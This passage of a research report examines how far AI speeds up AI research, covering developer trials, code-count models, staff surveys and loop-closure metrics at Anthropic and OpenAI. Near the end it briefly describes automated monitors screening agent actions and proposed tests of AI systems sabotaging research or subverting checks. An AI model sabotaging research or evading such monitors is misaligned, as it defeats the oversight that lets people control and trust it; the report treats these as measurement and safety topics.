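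METR doesn't trust these numbers, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. With AI, she needs 14.6 hours instead of 20, a saving of 27 per cent. If she keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the researchers measure no saving.

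Developers' reluctance doesn't prove that AI would have helped on the missing tasks, because the first trial showed that people can like a tool and believe it helps while it slows them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides better evidence. It reanalysed the follow-up data and found a speed-up of 6 per cent over the whole sample and 12 per cent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. By late 2025, then, developers' expectations partly predicted where AI helped, and the missing tasks were the ones where they expected it to help most. This supports METR's view that its estimate is probably a lower bound, but doesn't show how far above it the true figure lies.

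Two other problems probably bias the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they did finish make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who used agents also found it hard to report their hours, since they often worked on something else while the agent ran. Anyone who counted that whole period would overstate the time the task took with AI.

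At least one effect works in the other direction. Once they had agents, some developers shifted towards tasks that AI does well, and hours saved on a task that nobody would otherwise have done are worth less than they seem. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. On balance, the trial suggests that AI sped up these developers by late 2025, but METR calls it only very weak evidence of how much.

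METR is considering two other designs, as well as shorter and better-paid experiments. In the first, it would assign developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would need a larger sample to detect the same effect. In the second, METR would set the tasks itself, but they would be less like the developers' own work.

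### A company that set out to double its output

Field studies follow people who chose to use AI, so researchers don't have to ask anyone to give it up. But the researchers then need another way to estimate what would have happened without it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

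The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. This simple before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company.

To isolate the effect of AI, the study compares the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a 30 per cent increase, while those colleagues' output rises by 10 per cent. The estimated effect is then about 18 per cent, because 1.3 divided by 1.1 is about 1.18. The method works if the developer's output would have changed at the same rate as her colleagues' without AI, which would not be true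 if, for instance, she decided to work harder in the same month she started using AI.

He and colleagues' preferred estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times their earlier output at the level of AI use in April 2026. Only about 12 per cent came when a developer first started using AI. The rest came gradually as people used it more, but productive developers also use AI more, so their productivity may explain some of the link.

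The estimated effect depends a lot on the statistical method. When He and colleagues summarise the gain as a single average increase, their basic model gives 42 per cent. Allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month reduces this to 22 per cent. Two methods that compare each new user only with people who had not yet started give 14 and 18 per cent, and neither is significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these two estimates are too low because the methods attribute the steep rise in output in early 2026 to changes that affected everyone.

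That uncertainty affects estimates of how much a *better* model adds, which is the question that matters most for the feedback loop. The company's developers gained access to three new Claude models during the study, and He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each release. As a check, they also tested an invented release in August 2025, when none of the three came out. It appeared to raise output as much as the real ones. The data therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of developers' growing experience with them.

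Developers could also have gamed the public target by splitting their work into more pull requests or working longer. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and very little changed at the time of the announcement. These checks make gaming unlikely, but they don't measure how much the extra code was worth. METR's first trial illustrates that AI can make code longer without making it more useful.

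Reviewers had trouble keeping up, as pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The company handled the extra work mostly with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but gradual damage to the code could take longer to appear. Other developers report similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78 per cent of 239 respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

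### How the gain shrinks on the way to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from lines of code to releases, including the stages after a pull request is merged. It combines public records with Microsoft's data on AI use and covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that complete a task alone.

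The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180 per cent rise in commits thus comes with only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. In their model, output at each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with new effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by a factor of

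(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is the percentage rise in a stage's output from one per cent more input from the stage before, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means the input is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, multiplying the input by 2.8 raises the next stage's output by only 24 per cent and the following stage's by about 10 per cent. Even unlimited input would raise the next stage's output by no more than 26 per cent.

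Developers can use the time they save on coding to review code, so the real loss should be smaller than this formula gives. AI can also take over the later stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review helped most of the extra pull requests get through. The loss therefore depends on the tools and working habits of the period, and a laboratory that automates its slowest step would keep more of the gain in its final output.

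The study had no random assignment, and people tend to try a new tool when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Using controls from the previous year avoids including developers who use AI privately, but other changes between the two years could affect the comparison. The same method found very small effects for two coding tools without AI, which suggests that the matching removes most of the bias from busy periods.

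The figures in the table are averages of individual developers' percentage changes, so they can differ from the change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 11 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, so total output probably rose by less than the table suggests.

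The stages also cover different people. The release estimates exclude anyone who had no release in the weeks before adopting the tool. Among users of OpenAI's Codex agent, for example, the commit estimate covers 41,139 people and the release estimate only 3,033. This difference could explain some of the apparent shrinkage. Each release may also contain more than it used to, which can't be seen from the number of releases alone.

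App store data provide a separate check on whether users benefit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

### Experiments that would measure the loop

None of these studies was designed to measure AI research, and none isolates the effect of a better model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want a randomised trial in which some research teams get a newer model than others, while all teams have the same staffing levels and compute for experiments.

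Even a fairly noisy trial of this kind could help distinguish between the main positions in the debate, because they imply very different gains. Suppose the two models are 9 ECI points apart. If the loop is at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and the return to research is 1, teams with the newer model should get about four times as much done as teams with the older one. If the gain is 9 per cent per point, as Cunningham and colleagues derive from staff reports, they would get a little over twice as much done. Naam's estimate implies a gain of 14 to 31 per cent.

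Everyone in the trial would have some AI, so refusals should be less of a problem than in METR's follow-up. But the trial would have to run for months, since research projects are long and people need time to learn what a new model can do. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries from each other, or teams with the older model would benefit from the newer one.

Paying developers is a minor cost of these trials. METR's first trial involved roughly 500 hours of work, or about $74,000 at its hourly rate. A laboratory would be paying its researchers anyway, and its main loss would be the progress it gives up by withholding its best model from some of them. It could lose less by randomising the order in which teams receive each new model. He and colleagues recommend staggering introductions because this can separate the effect of a better model from that of practice. However, a delay of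 a few weeks would reveal little about long projects.

Another experiment would randomly assign teams twice the labour, twice the compute for experiments, both or neither, to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose that doubling labour alone raises output by 10 per cent, doubling compute alone raises it by 30 per cent, and doubling both raises it by 100 per cent. Doubling labour then raises output by 10 per cent with the original compute and by 54 per cent with twice the compute. In that case, a laboratory that added large numbers of AI researchers without more compute would gain little. If doubling labour instead raised output by about 40 per cent at either level of compute, a shortage of compute would limit recursive self-improvement much less.

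Cunningham and colleagues call this experiment expensive. They suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, which would cost less and test the input that the recursive-improvement thesis is about. A laboratory could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be quick and even cheaper, but the answers could be unreliable. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by nearly 40 percentage points, and these managers would be guessing about a situation they had never seen.

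In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed both experiments among the data they wanted. The only related estimate they cite for labour and compute used differences in relative prices and was inconclusive. They also note that experiments may need more compute as training runs grow, so a trial with small models might understate how scarce compute is for the largest ones.

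## What researchers report and what code counts imply

Without those experiments, an easier way to estimate research uplift inside a laboratory is to ask the staff. Another is to count the code they produce and work out how much research it represents. Both methods suggest that AI helps a lot and that the help is growing, but estimates for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 range from about 1.5-fold to fourfold.

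### Speed, value and total output

People who say that AI makes them more productive can mean different things. A researcher might spend 36 hours of her week on research that AI doesn't speed up, and 4 hours building a small website with AI. Without AI, the website would have taken her 120 hours. The whole week's work would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so in terms of speed AI has made her 3.9 times as productive.

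But without AI she would never have built the website. She would have spent those 4 hours on research. If the website is worth as much to her project as 6 hours of research, AI has raised the value of her week from 40 units to 42, or by 5 per cent. (The hours come from an example that METR gave in May 2026, and the worth of the website is an assumption.)

Tasks like the website are common. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and found that nobody would otherwise have started 27 per cent of the tasks Claude helped with, including small fixes and low-priority jobs, according to *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開* by the technology writer かわさき.

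Even a correct value figure for every employee doesn't give the laboratory's total research output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt models progress on algorithms as labour speed to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If everyone worked four times as fast with the same number of chips, algorithms would improve 2.15 times as fast. He attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't enlarge, so overall progress would be only 1.75 times as fast. He also finds a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the same formula then gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3 or 2.1 times.

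### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. One question was about speed and three were about value. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

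The median reported gain was threefold in speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold in value, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed gain to be higher, because of all the extra tasks that take little effort with AI, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. It was also surprised that answers to two of the value questions disagreed. Someone who says a month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in that month without it. The answers weren't consistent in this way, so the wording alone can noticeably change the result.

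On one of the value questions, respondents also gave figures for the past and future. The median was 1.3-fold for March 2025, twofold for March 2026 and 2.5-fold for March 2027. Each person recalled the first figure, estimated the second and predicted the third in a single sitting, so the rise may not reflect a real trend. Anyone who believes that AI is improving will give rising figures, whether or not they remember 2025 well. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether their forecasts match what they say later.

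The sample is another reason for caution. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part. Those who did may have had unusual views on AI. METR's own staff, who responded at a much higher rate, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know how badly developers misjudged their speed in its first trial and correct for it. They may also correct too much, or do work that AI helps with less.

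METR then examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Two others made claims that didn't fit what METR knows about AI agents. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR knew too little about the remaining two to judge. The highest answers therefore look unreliable, but they have little effect on a median, and METR considers averages of about twofold plausible.

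The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 per cent of their salary. This is consistent with a large benefit, but METR regards it as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the value of faster work and partly because METR had Claude guess the salaries.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's internal figures are higher and have risen faster.

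| Date | Respondents | Output compared with working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers | 1.5 times |
| Spring 2026 | 130 people with access to Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Users of Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Users of the strongest internal model | About 12 times |

The fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document on capabilities and safety that Anthropic published with the model in April. The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews used in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports it as an average and as double what staff had said about Mythos 5, hence the sixfold figure in the table. Infobae reports gains of *up to* twelvefold. It adds that METR considered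 the poll answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual gains are not the same as a faster company.

Greenblatt had similar doubts about the fourfold figure. Anthropic had not explained what the question was or how long people spent on it. "Fourfold uplift" could mean that AI is as useful as having everybody work four times as fast at everything, or as useful as having four times as many staff, which would help much less. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer in roughly this last sense, in which case the figure includes hours saved on work like the website. Greenblatt thought a fourfold uplift in the first sense very unlikely, and his own low-confidence guess was 1.55-fold.

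Anthropic's statements about the company as a whole were much more modest. The Mythos Preview system card put AI's effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of progress. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August risk report said the company still didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. These statements don't contradict the polls, because in Greenblatt's formula even a true fourfold gain in labour speed leaves the overall pace below a doubling.

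The formula also allows a rough check of the twelvefold figure. If staff worked 12 times as fast, overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast, near the top of METR's range for Anthropic. If AI caused 80 per cent of the doubling that METR estimated, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, which requires a 4.2-fold gain in labour speed. But with Greenblatt's other two exponents the required gain ranges from 3-fold to 14-fold, so the pace of progress can't rule out the twelvefold figure. There is also a delay, because the newest model contributed little to the development of the models that METR measured in October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to METR's findings that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

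### A survey that could understate AI

Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey.

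The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45 per cent. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, Anthropic could not have concluded that the chance was small.

METR thought two parts of the survey's framing could also nudge people towards answers that made the model look less capable. The survey opened with a statement to staff that Anthropic would use it to rule in or out ASL-4, a stricter level in its safety policy. The crucial question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

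Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the others, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never answered the question directly, so only 15 answers supported the claim. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

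METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use suggested this. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, more respondents and the option of giving any percentage. In its May report, METR also advised laboratories to ask managers or productivity researchers how much value employees produce, rather than the employees themselves.

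### From eight times the code to research uplift

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that nobody has audited the company's figures, which it published days after filing to go public.

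Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift, by which he means how much faster researchers would have to work at everything to get as much done without AI. He presents the result as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. His models share four assumptions:

- Before AI, researchers spent half their time on code.
- AI doesn't help with the other half.
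- Researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done.
- The new code is as good as the old code and no wordier.

The simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics:

research = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If β is 0.5 and researchers produce eight times as much code with no change in other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he concedes that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift falls to twofold if researchers spent a third of their time on code, and to 1.7-fold if they spent a quarter.

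Kwa's second model uses the same kind of formula as Demirer and colleagues, with σ now measuring how easily code can replace other work. With both inputs measured relative to their level before AI, it is

research = (β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Take σ = 0.5, so that ρ is −1. Kwa finds that code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes coding about 23 times as fast, because researchers respond by cutting coding from 50 to 17 per cent of their time. Other work now gets 83 per cent of their time instead of 50, so they do 1.66 times as much of it. The uplift is

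1 / (0.5 / 8 + 0.5 / 1.66) ≈ 2.75

Other values of σ give similar results:

| σ | Speed-up on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because the coding speed-up and the time spent coding must together account for the observed rise in code. If code can't replace other work, the speed-up must have been enormous, and it frees a lot of time, whereas if code replaces other work easily, people code nearly all day and a smaller speed-up is enough. The close agreement between the results is partly luck, since σ has almost no effect when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. Kwa rejects the first row because he finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend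 only 3.5 per cent of their time on code.

In the third model, AI speeds up routine code 27-fold and high-stakes code threefold, and neither kind can easily replace the other. If researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two, about three quarters of today's lines are routine. The total value of the code has then risen about 6.2-fold instead of eightfold, and the uplift is 2.49. Kwa considers any routine share from 30 to 90 per cent possible, which gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

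### Whether the code is still worth as much

All of these results are above two, but they depend on the new code being as good as the old. In the simplest model, discounting half of today's code leaves only a fourfold rise in useful code, which lowers the uplift to exactly two.

AI may write more lines to do the same job. Using METR's first trial, which tested older models, Kwa estimates that tasks done with AI produced 1.83 times as many lines as tasks done without it. Only ten developers had usable data, so the true figure could be from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, for which the third model gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

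Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the eightfold figure. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. The newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later rise should be real. But he points out that researchers who code very fast may no longer read the code, which can let it become longer than necessary.

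Some of the extra code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a whole statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa's models already account for the falling value of additional code, but not for code people write because it has become fun. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, thinks Kwa gives such problems too little weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold, and the simplest model gives an uplift of 1.6.

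The GitHub data of Demirer and colleagues are a reason not to rely on the simplest model. If those developers had spent half their time on code, their 17-fold rise in lines would imply a 4.2-fold uplift, yet releases rose by only 30 per cent. Releases are a crude measure too, and Anthropic's engineers may review their code more strictly than those developers do.

Anthropic writes of "the typical engineer", but Kwa understands its code figure as total code divided by the number of active contributors. A few people who run many agents could raise that average a lot. If they work on products rather than research, the effect on research is smaller than the average suggests.

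On the other side, Kwa assumes that AI is no help outside coding, which is surely too pessimistic. If it made the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, the simplest model would give 3.2 instead of 2.83. Overall, he thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above twofold, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems defensible, but Rush's discounts are not extreme and bring the result close to Greenblatt's guess.

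### How far the numbers constrain the loop

Exaggeration would not easily explain the rise in all of these figures. Merged code, Anthropic's polls and the recollections of METR's respondents all indicate a larger AI contribution in 2026 than in 2025, and the code count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The size of the contribution is much less certain, and it strongly affects the strength of the loop. With the fourfold figure, the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gave a loop strength of 0.56. If everything else is unchanged, Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift gives 0.37, and Greenblatt's 1.55-fold uplift gives 0.18, which is within Naam's range.

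The gain from one model to the next matters more to the loop, and the polls could be a better guide to it than they seem, because a constant exaggeration cancels out. If staff always overstate their productivity threefold, the reported rise from sixfold to twelvefold is really a rise from twofold to fourfold, which is still a doubling. But exaggeration probably grows as AI makes more low-value tasks easy enough to be worth doing. If it grew from threefold to fivefold between the two polls, true productivity rose by only 20 per cent, from twofold to 2.4-fold. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to ask the same people the same question about value with each new model, and compare a sample of the answers with the research those people finished.

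## Company records of how much research runs without people

Loop closure is the extent to which the cycle from idea to trained successor model runs without human work or decisions. It differs from research speed-up, because a researcher who gets twelve times as much done with AI may still make every decision herself. To measure loop closure, a laboratory can divide the cycle into steps and record who or what does each step, who or what checks it, and how often a person has to intervene.

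Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a research process that runs from choosing ideas to analysing results. With the later stages added, the cycle has about ten steps:

1. Choose a research question.
2. Decide which ideas get compute.
3. Design the experiment.
4. Write the code and prepare the data.
5. Run the experiment.
6. Analyse the results.
7. Decide which improvements go into the next large training run.
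8. Train the successor.
9. Test its abilities and its safety.
10. Deploy it.

The answers can differ a lot between steps. An agent might write all the code for an experiment, with automatic tests checking it and a person stepping in on one change in twenty. At step 7, an agent might draft a comparison of the candidates while a manager makes every decision.

A laboratory may also keep people on a step that AI could handle. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish automation from automatability. Company records show only automation, so low loop closure may reflect caution or habit as well as weak models.

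### Scales and metrics

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines closure by who or what validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, a test suite or another model scores the changes, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

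Chen and colleagues classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found nearly all of them in the middle category. They caution that the most advanced cases may be missing, because outsiders can see only the work that leading laboratories publish. Their scale also doesn't measure who sets the goal, so a system that validated all its own improvements would count as closed even if people had chosen what it should improve.

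Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which can be grouped by the question they help to answer.

| Question | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the work? | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams |
| Who does it in practice? | Staff surveys; researchers' time use; number of researchers and spread of their performance; split of compute between activities; compute as a share of research spending |
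| Who decides? | AI's role in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI systems may do without human approval |
| Does the checking work? | Tests in which an AI system tries to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; defect rates in AI output by level of review; real incidents of subversion |
| Is progress faster? | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |

Headcount, the split of compute and compute's share of spending are fairly easy to collect but also easy to misread. Compute's share of spending rises when agents replace staff, but also when the company buys more chips and replaces nobody. A list of agents' permissions is also easy to collect and is a much more direct measure of loop closure, though it shows only what agents may do. Finding out how often they do it requires comparing the list with the logs.

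Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures of this kind, including figures on productivity and agent use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed a value at which the figures would trigger limits. Chan and colleagues don't set one either.

### Why a fast loop can still contain people

Suppose each of the ten steps takes ten working days and has its own staff. A project takes 100 days, but the laboratory finishes one every ten days because each step is always working on a different project. AI then takes over nine steps and cuts each to one day. People still do step 7, which takes ten days as before.

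Now that nine tenths of the steps run without people, a project takes 19 days instead of 100. But step 7 still handles only one project every ten days, so the laboratory finishes no more projects than it used to, and half-finished ones pile up.

The laboratory would presumably move its idle staff to step 7. If ten times as many people could handle ten times as many projects, the laboratory would finish one project a day, a tenfold gain. But if the step is a single judgement about what to put into the next model, extra people may add very little. Closure of 90 per cent is compatible with either result.

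The�length of time the work waits for a person matters. If step 7 took a manager one hour, removing her would shorten a nine-day cycle by little more than 1 per cent. Self-sustaining acceleration could happen with her still in place. Her hour would become important only if the other steps became extremely fast. If they took ten minutes each, her hour would be 40 per cent of the cycle.

Removing people can also make a loop worse. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that models revising their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail to correct it and sometimes make the answer worse. Researchers have since gone back to checking revisions against something external, such as the results of running the code. Chen and colleagues call this a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

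### What the share of AI-written code leaves out

The best-known company figures measure how much code AI writes. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership estimates the share at over 90 per cent when scripts are included. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* reports a similar share at OpenAI, and Chan and colleagues cite 50 per cent of new code at Google. The companies don't all count the same thing, so ranking them by these figures would be unwise.

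A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that people write less. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic had reached eight times its 2024 level. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the rest would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, or 0.8 times if Claude wrote 90 per cent. AI may have added a great deal of code while replacing much less human coding than the percentages suggest.

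Writing code also falls mostly under step 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. So even when AI writes nearly all the code, the speed of the cycle can still depend on how quickly people review it.

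### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure that covers more of the cycle. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates research and development work on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

| Level | What AI does | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no person involved | None |
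| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less, down to no involvement at AL0 | Under 10% |

The AL3 figure follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. In February, Claude had led less than 1 per cent.

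Anthropic identified the work from its internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, and used its own models to rate it. These records are incomplete, so they may show that Claude led a task from start to finish even though a researcher fixed an agent's mistake without mentioning it. The index may also miss routine work by agents that nobody discussed on Slack.

The company's use of its own models as raters is the more serious weakness. A model may be too generous or too harsh towards work by other versions of itself. A constant bias would distort the 26 per cent but might leave the upward trend intact, while a change of rater between February and August could create part of the trend. The company could remedy this by using one fixed model for all months and having people re-rate a random sample without knowing which month each piece of work comes from.

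Even if the ratings were perfect, the jump from under 1 to 26 per cent would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. "Close human direction" and "supervises" differ in degree, so if a lot of the work was just below the line between them in February, a modest improvement in the models could have produced the jump. The share of work also may not match the share of progress, since one good decision about a training method can matter more than many bug fixes.

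Anthropic also published figures on how its agents are monitored. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

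On Chen and colleagues' scale, that barely counts as having a human on the loop. But these monitors screen for dangerous behaviour, and people at Anthropic still review code, so humans check more than the 50 transcripts.

### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

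The definition includes no success rate, so it is unclear what would have counted as failure. A system that completed one such task in five, with a person correcting it along the way, might qualify. The longest tasks in OpenAI's published data take four to eight hours, well short of a few days. Among the tasks of that length that agents completed successfully in the previous six months, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

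To get these figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge how each task ended, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If those tasks tend to be messier, the published success rates are too high for research as a whole.

Naam saw a plateau in this chart. Agents completed 86 per cent of tasks under 15 minutes without help, and they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July looked much like the average for the first seven months of the year. OpenAI had written that success rates generally rose over that period, but without separating unaided successes from those with human help.

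Newer data make "flat" hard to defend as a description of all tasks. In its November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded on their own:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

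The two horizons are estimates, not OpenAI's own figures. They were made by fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). Two points are very few for such a curve, and the 80 per cent horizon is far shorter than the tasks used to fit it, though it is close to Naam's 15 minutes. If the estimates are about right, agents became much better at tasks they sometimes complete, but the length of task they complete reliably hardly changed. Naam's plateau and OpenAI's doubling could then both be real.

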